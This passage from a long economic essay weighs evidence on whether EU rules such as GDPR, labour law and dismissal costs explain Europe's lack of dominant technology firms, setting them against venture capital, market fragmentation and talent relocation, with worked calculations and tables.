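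The smallest tenth of websites lost 21.49 percent of their visits over 18 months, and the largest tenth lost 9.04 percent. Visits to the largest sites therefore rose about 16 percent relative to visits to the smallest (0.9096 / 0.7851 = 1.16). But mid-sized sites lost the least, between 5.8 and 7.3 percent, so the largest sites shrank relative to them. About a quarter of all websites gained visits, which suggests that some people moved between sites instead of going online less.

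Miller and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit, because the traffic data may miss people who refuse tracking. They also mention that Lefrere and colleagues found no fall in total traffic to news websites. Even the smallest sites in Miller and colleagues' sample were popular somewhere, and the comparison by size does not show whether European sites lost more than American ones.

### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

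Draghi's figure of about 20 percent for the rise in EU firms' data costs probably comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024). The paper's first version gave 20 percent, and a 2026 revision gave 22.4 percent.

Demirer and colleagues used 2015–2021 records from a large cloud-computing company, which Johnson identifies as Microsoft. They compared European firms with similar American ones, leaving out multinationals. Two years after GDPR began to apply, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than expected from the comparison with American firms.

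Demirer and colleagues inferred the cost increase from these numbers, since the records do not show what firms spent on compliance. They modeled how firms combine data with computing, then calculated how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to cut back as much as they did. This implied cost includes security, record-keeping and the risk of fines.

A 22 percent rise in the cost of data raises a firm's total costs by much less, because most firms spend little on data. The paper estimates that production costs rose by about 0.6 percent for software firms, 0.2 percent for services and 0.1 percent for manufacturers. These increases add up to €18.1 billion a year, but a 0.6 percent difference could hardly determine by itself whether a European company can compete with Google.

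The average may hide a heavier burden on start-ups whose product depends on personal data. Demirer and colleagues found smaller cost increases at larger firms, and their estimate leaves out any harm to innovation. The estimate also holds only if GDPR caused the gap in cloud use, which Martin and von Grafenstein doubt.

Bruegel objects that GDPR raises the cost of data by design. The law requires firms to process only the data they need, so a fall in storage is partly what lawmakers wanted and does not show that the law is inefficient. This is a good reply to people who call GDPR badly designed, but it does not answer the claim that GDPR holds European firms back. A firm that gives up useful data loses the same advantage whether or not lawmakers intended it. If much of the deleted data was of little use, though, the fall in storage exaggerates what firms lost.

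### Stronger incumbents and missing European ones

People often blame GDPR both for entrenching Google and for leaving Europe without technology giants. The first complaint is about one company's market share, and the second is about where large companies come from. The vendor study supports only the first, and for most vendors only for a few months. It also contradicts the idea that strict rules lead to markets without dominant firms, because Google already led several of these vendor markets before GDPR and its share grew when the law began to apply.

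Both complaints could still be true. If GDPR made Google harder to displace, European challengers would have been less likely to become giants. But a Boston start-up that wanted Google's European customers would have faced the same obstacle, so the rule would have disadvantaged European firms only to the extent that they relied more than American ones on customers in Europe. GDPR also came too late to explain why the leaders were originally American.

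Some of the burden may have fallen more heavily on foreign companies. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue, which gives a site that earns little from Europeans more reason to be cautious.

### From fewer entrants to fewer giants

The studies of venture capital and apps raise a different possibility, that Europe lacks giants because fewer companies start there. How much this matters depends on how many giants Europe would otherwise have been likely to produce.

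Suppose n start-ups enter a region over some period, and each has the same small, independent chance p of becoming dominant. The expected number of dominant firms is L = np. The chance of getting none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−L) when p is small. If entry halves and the remaining start-ups have the same prospects as before, the expected number falls to L/2 and the chance of none rises to about exp(−L/2).

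In a region where one giant would be expected, the chance of having none would rise from 37 to 61 percent. Where the expected number is 0.2, the chance would rise from 82 to 90 percent.

If GDPR halved entry, the same formula gives a chance of 1 − exp(−L/2) that at least one giant was among the start-ups that never appeared. That chance is 39 percent when L is 1 and 10 percent when L is 0.2, so a region with modest prospects would probably not have lost a giant even if entry had halved.

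Halving is also a high estimate. It is close to the reported fall in new apps, but venture deals fell by about a quarter at most. Johnson reports that Koutroumpis and colleagues found 12 percent less entry in the British industries that the privacy regulator scrutinised most than in others. A 12 percent fall would raise the chance of no giant only from 37 to 41 percent when L is 1, and from 82 to 84 percent when L is 0.2.

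The calculation assumes that the lost start-ups were as promising as the rest. It overstates the harm if they were the weakest, and may understate it if the rule mostly deterred ambitious projects. If the lost start-ups accounted for a share s of the region's chances of producing a giant, the chance of no giant becomes exp(−L(1 − s)). In each row of this table, half of all start-ups disappear.

| Share of the region's chances lost | Chance of no giant, L = 1 | Chance of no giant, L = 0.2 |
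|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 82% |
| 10% (mostly weak start-ups) | 41% | 84% |
| 50% (typical start-ups) | 61% | 90% |
| 80% (mostly ambitious start-ups) | 82% | 96% |

The evidence is mixed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell slightly less than the number of all new apps, so the lost apps were probably a little weaker than average. But venture funding fell most for young companies selling to consumers, as Google and Facebook once were, and German firms shifted towards less original products. None of it covers the few companies with a real chance of worldwide dominance, so a researcher could defend any row of the table.

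The formula also assumes that a start-up's chances do not depend on its competition. Suppose a market has room for one leader, and three regions each have 100 equally promising start-ups. Each region then has a 67 percent chance of not producing the leader. If entry halves in one region, that region has 50 of the 250 remaining start-ups, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If entry halves everywhere, each region has 50 of 150, and the chance is still 67 percent. The app market may be closer to the case where entry halves everywhere, because European developers' apps disappeared about as often as other developers' apps.

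## Studies of labour, bankruptcy and antitrust rules

The clearest evidence that rules can change firm size comes from general business rules rather than from GDPR. Some of these rules apply only to firms above a certain number of employees, so researchers can compare firms above and below the threshold in the same country, with the same courts and capital markets.

### French firms with 49 employees

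Between 1995 and 2007, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the government details of every employment contract each month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also became more expensive for the firm.

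Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records to count French firms of each size and found a bulge just under the regulatory threshold of 50 employees, then a sharp drop. American data show no such bulge. Of the French firms with 49 employees, 12 percent had 49 again the following year, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

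The bulge shows that firms disliked the duties, but it does not measure how much the duties cost larger firms. To estimate that cost, Garicano and colleagues used a pattern known as a power law. In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily with size, and in the French data each doubling of size divides the number by about 3.5. Above 50 employees, the number falls at the same rate but from a lower starting point, so there are fewer firms of every larger size than the pattern predicts. A cost that grows with every worker would produce this lasting shift, unlike a one-off cost of crossing the line. The estimated cost is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

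In Garicano and colleagues' model, the duties made large firms about 5 percent smaller and small firms about 6 percent larger, because wages fell and small firms didn't have to comply. They estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if French wages could fall freely. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. The 2.3 percent tax, for example, ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 percent under different assumptions about how quickly a firm's efficiency declines as it grows.

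The 50-employee threshold also affected innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of French firms that innovate dips just below it. When their export markets grew, most firms patented more, but those just under the threshold increased their patenting much less, as one would expect if they did not want to grow. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties imposed at the threshold reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

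However, the loss was entirely in minor improvements. Patents that later inventors cited often, or whose text was unusually original, did not become rarer. Aghion and colleagues explain that a small improvement might take a firm from 49 employees to 52, which isn't worth the new duties, while a breakthrough could take it far past the threshold. These duties therefore probably did little to stop a future Google, which would need a breakthrough.

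### Why these results say little about giants

Garicano and colleagues estimated their main results on firms with 10 to 1,000 employees, while Google has well over 100,000. A company of that size would still be very large if the 5 percent reduction applied to it. In their model, the duties also leave the ranking of firms unchanged, so the same firm would be the largest with or without them.

The model has no network effects, though. In a market where the slightly larger firm attracts its rivals' customers, a company with a 5 percent handicap might lose the lead. The French data can't show whether this happens, because they contain too few firms that came close to leading a world market.

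Founders who hope to employ thousands of people also have little reason to stop at 49. The bulge at 49 consists of firms that would have gained little from a few more employees, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how the most ambitious companies behave.

The method detects only costs that begin at the 50-employee threshold. If a rule burdened every French firm equally, the size distribution would have no bulge at 50, and the estimate would not include the rule's cost. The 2.3 percent is therefore the extra cost for firms above the threshold, not the full cost of French labour law.

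### The cost of closing a failed project

A different argument about labour law applies directly to large technology companies. Coatanlem and Coste (2024), in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*, argue that European companies sensibly stick to safer products, such as cars and chemicals, because most attempts at new technology fail and strict dismissal law makes failure expensive.

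Coatanlem and Coste first estimated that restructuring costs about ten times as much in Western Europe as in the United States. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) then used company accounts to examine about 250 restructuring plans and found a smaller but still large gap. Companies spent an average of 31 months' pay per job cut in Germany and 7 in the United States.

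Their example is a software project that costs 20 million to develop. If it succeeds, it becomes a business with annual sales of 100 million and a market value of 400 million. If it fails, the company has to dismiss the staff, at a cost of 19 million in the United States or 85 million in Germany. With a 20 percent chance of success, the project's expected value in millions is

United States: 0.2 × 400 − 20 − 0.8 × 19 = 44.8

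Germany: 0.2 × 400 − 20 − 0.8 × 85 = −8.

Only the American company should go ahead, although the product and the odds are the same for both. If the chance of success were 50 percent, both should go ahead, because the project would be worth 170.5 million in the United States and 137.5 million in Germany. By Coatanlem and Coste's own numbers, German companies can afford a failure rate of up to about 78 percent, compared with 91 percent for American companies, although the two say German companies can't afford projects that fail more than half the time.

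The example also assumes that a failed project has as many employees as a business with sales of 100 million. A company whose project fails in development never hires most of those people. If the 20 million covered only one year of staff pay, dismissing the staff in Germany would cost about 42 million, and the project would be worth 26 million. The argument therefore works best for products that fail after a company has hired many people to sell and run them.

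The time it takes to cut jobs may matter as much as the money it costs. Meta announced 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, had made most of them by May, and hired thousands of engineers as it moved into AI. German companies planning large cuts expected them to take 4.3 years on average. In France, a company that has cut jobs may not hire people with similar skills for a year.

### Comparing countries by dismissal cost

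Coatanlem and Coste compared dismissal costs with what each country's technology and biotech companies spend on research and development (R&D). The table shows eight of their ten countries.

| Country | Cost per job cut, in months of pay | Technology and biotech R&D, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.3 | 2.9% |
| United States | 7 | 1.6% |
| Sweden | 10 | 1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 0.6% |
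| Germany | 31 | 0.6% |
| France | 38 | 0.4% |
| Italy | 52 | 0.1% |
| Spain | 63 | 0.1% |

The relationship is very strong, but some of the costs are doubtful. The Danish average counts several plans as free because the companies reported no cost, including two in which the drug maker Novo Nordisk cut 2,300 jobs. The Italian and Spanish averages include many banks and former state monopolies with powerful unions. Coatanlem and Coste say that in their business experience, Italian plans cost 24 to 30 months' pay, about half the figure in the table.

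These errors probably don't explain the gap between Germany and the United States. Vallourec, a French maker of steel tubes, cut jobs in several countries, and its accounts imply costs of 38 months' pay in France, 25 to 39 in Germany and 2.3 in the United States.

The Nordic countries are the most useful cases because Denmark and Sweden have the same EU digital rules as Germany but much lower costs for dismissing workers. Their companies' high R&D spending suggests that EU digital rules do not by themselves prevent heavy investment in new technology. But Denmark's best-known success is Novo Nordisk, a drug company, and platform rules have little effect on drug research. Denmark also has no dominant internet company, though a country of about six million people would be unlikely to have one anyway.

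Coatanlem and Coste also use Denmark as a before-and-after test. Private R&D there rose by 125 percent in the eight years after labour reforms began in 1994, compared with 60 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Germany. However, the reforms mainly changed training and benefits for unemployed people, and Danish employers could already dismiss workers fairly easily. Private R&D also grew about as fast in Finland. The test is therefore weak evidence that cheaper dismissal raises R&D.

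Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. Griffith and Macartney, whose work Aghion and colleagues review, compared patents from the same multinationals' subsidiaries in different countries. Subsidiaries in countries with strict dismissal law had fewer radical inventions but no fewer minor ones, which supports Coatanlem and Coste and is the opposite of the French result. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found more innovation where dismissal was harder, both across four rich countries and across American states. They argue that employees put more effort into new ideas when an employer can't use the threat of dismissal to take the rewards.

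The European Commission's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) reports that firms in countries with stricter dismissal law adopt AI less, especially if they are large and well established. But the finding is about firms that use AI rather than firms that build it, and other differences between the countries could also explain it.

### Why start-ups may escape the cost

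Most dominant technology firms began as start-ups, which are much less affected by dismissal law. German law exempts most firms with ten or fewer employees from its main dismissal protections, and the French duties start only at 50. Severance pay at a small German company is half a month's salary per year of service, according to a reader's comment on *Failure Costs*, a Silicon Continent newsletter article about the argument. An employee with two years' service would get one month's pay, compared with an average of 31 months in large restructurings.

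In another comment, a venture investor doubts that restructuring costs make European funds much more cautious. A fund can lose only what it invested in a failed start-up, while a large company has to pay to close a failed division.

Coatanlem and Coste left out plans with fewer than 100 job cuts, so their data cannot settle this. They reply that companies with more than 1,000 employees do over 80 percent of American technology R&D, and that the cost of failure in large companies also lowers the returns of European venture funds. Their argument is a reasonable explanation for why Europe's established companies were slow to move into AI, but a weaker one for the lack of a European OpenAI or Anthropic, since both began with few employees to dismiss.

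Coatanlem and Coste would loosen dismissal protection only for high earners. *For a Labor Day Against the Threat of Social Competitiveness*, an essay from the policy institute that published their work (IEP@BU), objects that weak protection leaves the public and poorer workers to pay for the profits of technology companies. This objection is a reason to be careful about reform, but it doesn't weaken the claim that costly dismissal discourages risky projects.

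### Bankruptcy law

Harsh bankruptcy law could discourage founders in a similar way. In an essay for the online publication ProMarket, Bradford counts it among the true causes of Europe's technology gap but does not estimate how many companies Europe has lost because of it. Bradford also says that failure carries more stigma in Europe, which could deter founders even under a lenient law.

Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind, whom Silicon Continent quotes, found that countries with high firing costs have smaller and less productive high-risk sectors. They think bankruptcy rules matter too because, like firing costs, they affect how cheaply a firm can abandon a technology that fails. But their model uses a single number for the cost of cutting jobs, so it can't show how much bankruptcy law contributes.

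Bankruptcy law may also have a smaller effect on the companies most likely to become giants. Shareholders in a failed company normally lose only what they invested, so bankruptcy law is hardest on founders who have personally guaranteed a loan. A restaurant owner may well have done so, but a start-up that raises venture capital usually sells shares instead of borrowing. Bankruptcy law still differs between EU countries, so researchers could compare founders who are all subject to the GDPR but face different penalties for failure.

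### When weaker enforcement reduces entry

Antitrust law restrains large firms, and weaker enforcement may harm small ones. In 2013, the US Department of Justice closed four of its seven antitrust field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia, to save money. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (Zhang, 2024) used the closures as a natural experiment, since the government did not base them on how local start-ups were doing.

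Using difference-in-differences, Zhang found that the number of companies receiving their first venture capital fell by 11.8 percent in the states those offices had overseen, relative to other states. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 95 percent confidence interval, from a fall of about 23 percent to a rise of 1 percent, just includes zero. The comparison states included California and New York, where an unrelated boom would make the closures look harmful.

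Zhang's evidence on existing start-ups is stronger. Those now further from an antitrust office raised about 17 percent less venture capital a year, a result significant at the 1 percent level. The loss was concentrated in industries with a few large firms, where start-ups have most to fear from unfair tactics, and Zhang found no significant effect in more competitive industries. Start-ups in the affected areas were also less likely to go public. However, Zhang cites a conflicting study by Deng, which found that established firms near the closed offices lost some market power, although weaker enforcement should have helped them.

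If Zhang is right, a country can lose start-ups by enforcing a rule less, just as it can shrink its larger firms by adding duties that start at 50 employees. A single score for how heavily a country regulates would combine rules with opposite effects, and Garicano and colleagues warn that adding up legal provisions in this way "has a large arbitrary component". "Regulation" is therefore too broad a cause to test, and a test has to specify a particular rule, the firms it binds and the outcome it is supposed to change.

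## Evidence for capital, market fragmentation and talent as causes

The main alternatives to the regulatory explanation are scarce venture capital, a market divided by language and national law, and the loss of talented people to America. They need the same scrutiny as regulation because Europe had all of these possible handicaps at the same time as strict rules. In a Munich doctoral thesis, *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape*, Weik (2023) lists many proposed causes of Europe's weak start-up record, including regulation, and finds "little systematic evidence" on which of them matter.

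### The venture capital gap

Jin and colleagues report that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. In an economy of $20 trillion, that difference is $100 billion a year.

Scarce capital should hurt most when a company has to spend heavily for years before it earns much. Large investments usually need large funds. A fund that splits its money equally among 20 companies needs $1 billion to invest $50 million in each. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11.

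Bradford writes that European companies can often raise their first rounds at home but rely on American money to grow. The same is true in AI. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), EU investors provide most of the money in EU AI start-ups' funding rounds below €10 million, but only 26 percent in rounds above €25 million.

Seven of the ten most valuable companies in December 2025 had relied mainly on venture funds when they were young, according to Jackson and Strebulaev. This does not show that the funds made them successful, because venture investors look for companies likely to succeed anyway. In *The Venture Mindset and the Era of Disruption*, slides for a talk, Strebulaev (2025) gives similar figures and declares that "venture capital caused all these changes". The figures alone are no better evidence for that claim than Europe's lack of dominant firms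 is for the claim that its rules are to blame.

### The American pension reform

The best causal evidence for capital comes from a change in American pension law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 required pension trustees to invest prudently. Most trustees took this to mean ordinary stocks and bonds, and venture funding almost stopped (Financial History, 2023). Venture capitalists lobbied for a looser interpretation, which the Department of Labor adopted in June 1979. Venture funds raised $4.5 billion a year from 1982 to 1987, up from $0.1 billion a year a decade earlier (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015).

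The economists Gornall and Strebulaev treated the reform as a natural experiment. Before it, the United States did not produce top public companies at a higher rate than other large, rich countries. Afterwards, it produced twice as many as they did. They conclude that the venture capital industry caused the rise of a fifth of today's 300 largest American public companies, or about 60. They also estimate that three quarters of the largest venture-backed companies would not exist, or would be smaller, without the industry.

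This is better evidence than a comparison of Europe and America today, because it includes a period before the change. The United States already had one language and a continental market in 1960, so these advantages alone cannot explain why it pulled ahead only later. They might still help explain the timing if computers and the internet made a large home market more valuable than it had been for earlier industries.

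But Gornall and Strebulaev also infer an effect from the absence of giant companies in other rich countries. They use those countries' records to estimate what America would have produced without the reform, so anything else that favoured American companies after the 1970s counts as an effect of venture capital. The liability reforms that Chander credits came in the 1990s, so the two accounts partly explain the same companies, and comparing countries cannot show how much each cause contributed.

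Competition between countries can also make the American reform's effect look too large. If a market has room for only one world leader and American capital helps an American company take that position, a company in Germany or Japan loses its chance. The comparison countries then do worse than they would have done without the reform.

The timing is also more complicated than a single change in 1979. The low starting figure of $0.1 billion includes years when the 1974 law was holding down investment, so part of the later rise was a recovery. Another rule, completed in 1986, made it easier for pension plans to invest in venture funds by exempting many fund managers from the strict duties of pension trustees.

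The reform also does not help separate the effect of capital from that of regulation. A pension rule had cut off venture funding, and a looser reading of the same rule restored it. Someone who credits venture capital for America's giants is therefore partly crediting a change in general business rules, though not in digital ones.

### Whether capital is scarce or follows opportunity

Jin and colleagues concede that low venture investment in Europe could reflect a shortage of promising companies rather than money. In that case, Europe's weak technology industry would be partly causing the lack of capital.

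*Venture Capital and Growth of Young High-Tech Firms in the EU* (Pantea and Tkacik, 2021) reviewed 22 studies from 12 EU countries that estimated how companies would have done without venture capital. Most found that it helped the companies that received it. But investors had chosen these companies, and additional capital might have to go to weaker ones.

More money can also create new companies. After the American pension reform, the rate at which scientists started businesses more than doubled. The response was strongest among scientists in fields that relied little on physical assets, the fields venture investors tend to prefer.

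AI funding figures are easier to explain if capital follows opportunity. The table gives 2025 venture investment in AI, in billions of dollars, from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

| Region | Received by its AI companies | Invested worldwide by its venture investors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 194 | 124 |
| EU | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| China | 13.9 | 17.2 |
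| United Kingdom | 13.8 | 20.7 |

The investor's country is not identified for about $36 billion of the investment. Even if all of that came from American investors, at least $34 billion reached American AI companies from abroad (194 − 124 − 36). British investors put more money into AI companies worldwide than British AI companies received. Evidently, a country's investors can have money for AI and still put much of it into companies elsewhere.

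A few deals also have a large effect on the totals. The five largest of 2025 raised nearly $63 billion, about four times as much as all the EU's AI companies combined. Investors make deals of that size with companies that already lead or come close, so part of the funding gap results from where the leading companies are.

China is a difficult case for the capital explanation. Its AI companies received slightly less venture capital than the EU's, yet they are much closer to the frontier. One reason is that China has large internet companies, such as Alibaba, that develop models themselves, and venture capital figures leave out what companies spend on their own projects. Europe has fewer companies that could do the same, and those it has are cautious. The European Commission reports that established European companies supply 25 percent of the venture capital invested in the EU but only 15 percent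 of the venture capital for AI.

European start-ups had raised $58.7 billion in 2026 by November, Krudy (2026) reports in *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe*. American firms supplied 70 percent of that money, and AI companies received 68 percent. Dina (2026) also describes a recovery in European funding in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*. AI's share of funding in Europe is now about the same as its worldwide share of almost two thirds, which International Business Times reports in *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

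These investors came even though GDPR was in force and the AI Act was taking effect. Their arrival weakens both the claim that European companies cannot get capital and the claim that the rules keep investors away. It does not refute either claim, because investment might have been higher under other rules, and a worldwide boom can hide Europe's disadvantages.

### What start-ups gain by moving to America

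European start-ups that move to America offer another test. If Europe lacks capital, they should raise more money after moving. If it lacks customers, they should also sell more, and if it lacks acquirers, they should be more likely to be acquired at a profit.

Weik collected the headquarters histories of about 11,000 start-ups from 17 European countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2014. Those that moved to the United States already had more money and more patents, on average, at their first funding round. This difference biases a comparison of movers with stayers, but Weik uses the comparison to set an upper limit on the benefit of moving. Suppose moving would raise revenue by 50 percent for 10 start-ups in 100 and do nothing for the rest. If only those 10 move, the average gain among movers is 50 percent, but if all 100 moved, it would be 5 percent. The comparison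 therefore overstates the benefit for a typical start-up, and if it shows no advantage in some area, Europe is probably not a handicap there.

The movers raised much more venture capital, produced more patents and were larger when their investors sold their stakes. But their revenue was no higher for up to eight years after moving, and their losses were bigger. They were also no more likely to list on a stock exchange or be bought for more than twice the capital invested. Extra funding statistically accounted for much of their advantage in patents and size. Weik concludes that Europe's main obstacle is its venture capital market and that its product markets matter little, if at all.

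The upper limit holds only if the start-ups that moved were stronger on the measure being compared, which is doubtful for revenue. In another chapter, written with Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun, Weik finds that start-ups without revenue were more likely to move. Such companies may have been years from selling anything, so their late start could hide a real benefit from American customers.

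The extra funding is also hard to interpret. A company that moves gets closer to American investors but also comes under American courts and employment law, so investors may be providing more money partly because of the different legal system. The start-ups first raised money by 2014 and usually moved within a few years, so the results provide little evidence about GDPR.

*What Is the US Comparative Advantage in Entrepreneurship* (Conti and Guzman, 2023) found wider benefits for Israeli start-ups that moved to America. They raised more money, were more likely to register an American trademark, and were acquired more often and at higher prices, though they did not produce more patents. Conti and Guzman credit America's consumers and corporate buyers as well as its investors. Israel has about ten million people, so its start-ups may gain more from a larger market than German or French ones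 do. Weik suggests that markets for products and companies have also become more global since many of the Israeli start-ups moved.

Weik also describes an earlier study by Guzman of American start-ups that moved to Silicon Valley between 1996 and 2005. The start-ups gained in funding, patents and sales growth, although the same federal law applied before and after the move. Being close to investors and other technology companies can therefore matter a great deal even when digital rules stay the same.

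### Language and national law

Bradford points out that Amazon, which began by selling books, could sell the same English-language books across the United States. A European bookseller would have needed a different stock for each language. National laws also divide the market, because a company expanding across Europe may have to adapt its contracts or consumer terms to each country.

The EU could replace its 27 national company laws with one, but legal reform will achieve little if the main barrier is language, which the EU cannot unify.

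Comparing certain pairs of places could help separate the effects of language and law. Austria and Germany share a language but have different national laws, while Belgium's Dutch and French speakers share most of their business law. If online shops sell easily from Germany to Austria but rarely across Belgium's language border, language is probably the larger barrier. The opposite pattern would suggest that law is. Researchers would also have to allow for distance and taste, since Belgians on either side of the language border may want different products.

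Economists often express barriers inside a market as the tariff that would reduce trade by the same amount, as the International Monetary Fund has done for the EU. Such figures sound as if someone had added up the cost of national rules, but they usually come from trade that seems to be missing. Suppose that French customers buy a quarter as much from German companies as a model predicts for two regions of one country. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by about 4 percent, the equivalent tariff t satisfies

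(1 + t)⁴ = 4,

which gives 41 percent. If customers are more sensitive to price, so that the exponent is 8, the same missing trade is equivalent to a tariff of only 19 percent. In either case, the estimate includes every reason why French people buy less from Germany, including language and loyalty to local brands. Attributing all of it to national rules is another use of the method of residues.

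Green found that smaller European countries such as Sweden do better at producing technology leaders than Germany and France, which also counts against a simple version of the fragmentation explanation. If a large home market were essential, Germany and France should produce most of Europe's technology leaders. A Swedish founder may plan for foreign customers from the start because the home market is so small, while a German founder can build a respectable business without leaving Germany. Green also credits good technical education and simple public administration. In Estonia, for example, founders can register a company online within hours.

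Language differences should matter less for AI than they did for online shops, because a developer can serve customers in dozens of languages with one model. Fragmentation is therefore a more convincing reason for the lack of a European Amazon than of a European OpenAI.

The fragmentation explanation can also support EU regulation. Lawmakers intended GDPR partly to replace differing national privacy laws with one set of rules. Repealing it would not necessarily create American conditions in Europe, because member states might write 27 separate privacy laws, which a start-up could find harder to follow. Common rules do not remove fragmentation entirely, since national authorities may interpret them differently. Green recommends central enforcement where this happens and welcomes the European Commission's EU Inc. proposal, which would create EU-wide rules for new, innovative companies.

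### Companies and people that leave

A region can also lose future leading companies because founders and skilled workers move away. About 6 percent of the start-ups in the study by Weik, Achleitner and Braun moved their headquarters to another country, and 86 percent of those went to the United States. According to CEFS, the research centre where the three worked, the companies that moved account for 17 percent of the value of all the start-ups, so their average value was about three times that of the companies that stayed.

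Even so, Europe would not have closed the gap with the United States by keeping every start-up that moved away. If those start-ups had become just as valuable at home, start-ups based in Europe would together be worth about a fifth more (100 / 83 = 1.20). In 2021 the United States had nearly four times as many private start-ups worth over $1 billion as Europe did.

Other estimates of relocation are lower. *New evidence on startup relocation*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the rate at 3.3 to 4.3 percent for European start-ups with venture capital and 0.3 to 0.5 percent for comparable ones without it. Science|Business quotes Michiel Scheffer, president of the European Innovation Council, as saying there are "a lot of urban legends" about start-ups leaving. *The new argonauts* (Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack, 2024) found that 1.4 percent of venture-backed companies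 worldwide had moved to another country. They tended to move to places with more investors, especially investors with links to their existing ones. This does not fit the idea that companies move mainly to find workers or customers.

Portugal Global's *Why innovative startups and scaleups relocate from the EU* reports that most companies that move their headquarters keep some activities, such as engineering, in the EU. But Weik and colleagues found that among companies that moved and later listed on a stock exchange, an average of 65 percent of employees worked outside the founding country.

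American investors seem to cause some of these moves. In Weik and colleagues' data, start-ups with American venture capital were 10 percentage points more likely to move, but founders who already planned to leave may have looked for American investors. To test this, Weik used the amount of money flowing into American buyout funds, which buy established companies rather than start-ups. Pension funds and other large investors often treat buyout and venture funds as one category, so when they put more into buyouts, American venture funds also tend to have more to spend, regardless of what is happening among European start-ups. European start-ups that received American capital for this reason were more likely to be sold to an American buyer or listed on an American stock exchange, and their founders were more likely to emigrate to America.

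The test fails if the same financial booms also make American companies more eager to buy start-ups. If the test holds, the current wave of American investment could help European companies grow but also move some of them and their founders to America. More European capital would then keep some talent in Europe.

Company relocations are only part of the loss, because many people leave before they start one. Bradford cites a study by the National Foundation for American Policy which found that 55 percent of America's billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder. UCLA Anderson Review notes that most immigrant founders start their companies in the United States, often after studying there. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, emigrated from the Soviet Union as a child, so a count of relocated start-ups would not include him.

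The 55 percent figure shows that immigrants matter to American success, but it does not measure how many dominant firms Europe lost. It covers only successful companies in one country, and many of the founders came from outside Europe. Some of the European founders might never have started a comparable company at home, where investors and experienced colleagues were harder to find.

Green also reports that more tech talent now flows from the United States to Europe than the other way. This counts against a general drain of tech workers from Europe today, but frontier AI depends on a small group of researchers who may not follow the general pattern. Korinek and Vipra say that these researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, which suggests that they will go where the capital is.

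### Why shares of blame depend on the order

These causes affect each other. GDPR seems to have deterred some venture deals, American pension law first blocked capital and then released it, and capital draws founders abroad. Law also affects the supply of talent. Immigration rules determine who may come, and Bradford notes that several EU countries allow employers to stop staff from joining a rival. Founders tend to name several of these causes together. INSME's *Relocation trends of EU Startups and Scaleups*, which discusses a study by the European Investment Bank, lists capital, larger markets and friendlier regulation as reasons to move abroad.

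When causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no single answer to what percentage of the gap each one explains. Suppose a region would have eight dominant firms with lenient rules and plenty of capital. Strict rules halve that number and scarce capital divides it by four, leaving one firm and a gap of seven. Strict rules account for four of the missing firms if their effect is counted first, but only one if it is counted after the effect of scarce capital.

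| Removed first | Firms gained by changing the rules | Firms gained by adding capital | Share of the gap due to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 1 (from 1 to 2) | 6 (from 2 to 8) | 14% |
| Scarce capital | 4 (from 4 to 8) | 3 (from 1 to 4) | 57% |

Both calculations use the same facts. A government that changes only the rules should expect one more firm, but if it has already fixed the capital market, it should expect four more, because there are more firms for the rules to affect. Averaging the two orders gives the rules a 36 percent share, which treats the causes evenly but does not describe what any actual reform would do.

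According to the European Commission, American companies raised €1.33 trillion in venture capital between 2020 and 2025, 34 percent of it for AI, while European companies raised €252 billion, 18 percent of it for AI. That is about €452 billion for AI in America and €45 billion in Europe. How much of this gap is attributed to Europe's smaller venture capital total depends on the order of the calculation. Raising that total to the American level would close 48 percent of the gap if done before raising AI's share to the American level, and 90 percent if done after.

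The problem is worse when either cause alone is enough. If strict rules would prevent every dominant firm, and scarce capital would too, removing only one of them changes nothing. The whole effect is then attributed to whichever cause is removed second.

Shares also change if one cause produces part of another. In the example with eight firms, suppose that half of the capital handicap exists because strict rules deter investors. Changing the rules would then raise the number of firms from one to four, doubling it once directly and again by attracting capital. If the rules were removed first, their share would be 43 percent instead of 14. A researcher who compared only regions with equal amounts of capital would miss the second doubling. A figure such as the 2026 estimate that regulation explains about 2 percent of a gap therefore means little without knowing which other causes the calculation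 held fixed.

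## Early studies and surveys of AI regulation

Two comparisons of Europe and the United States around the time of the AI Act reached opposite conclusions. A university thesis found that AI start-ups became scarcer in the EU relative to the United States after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, found that AI patenting grew faster in Europe than in the United States.

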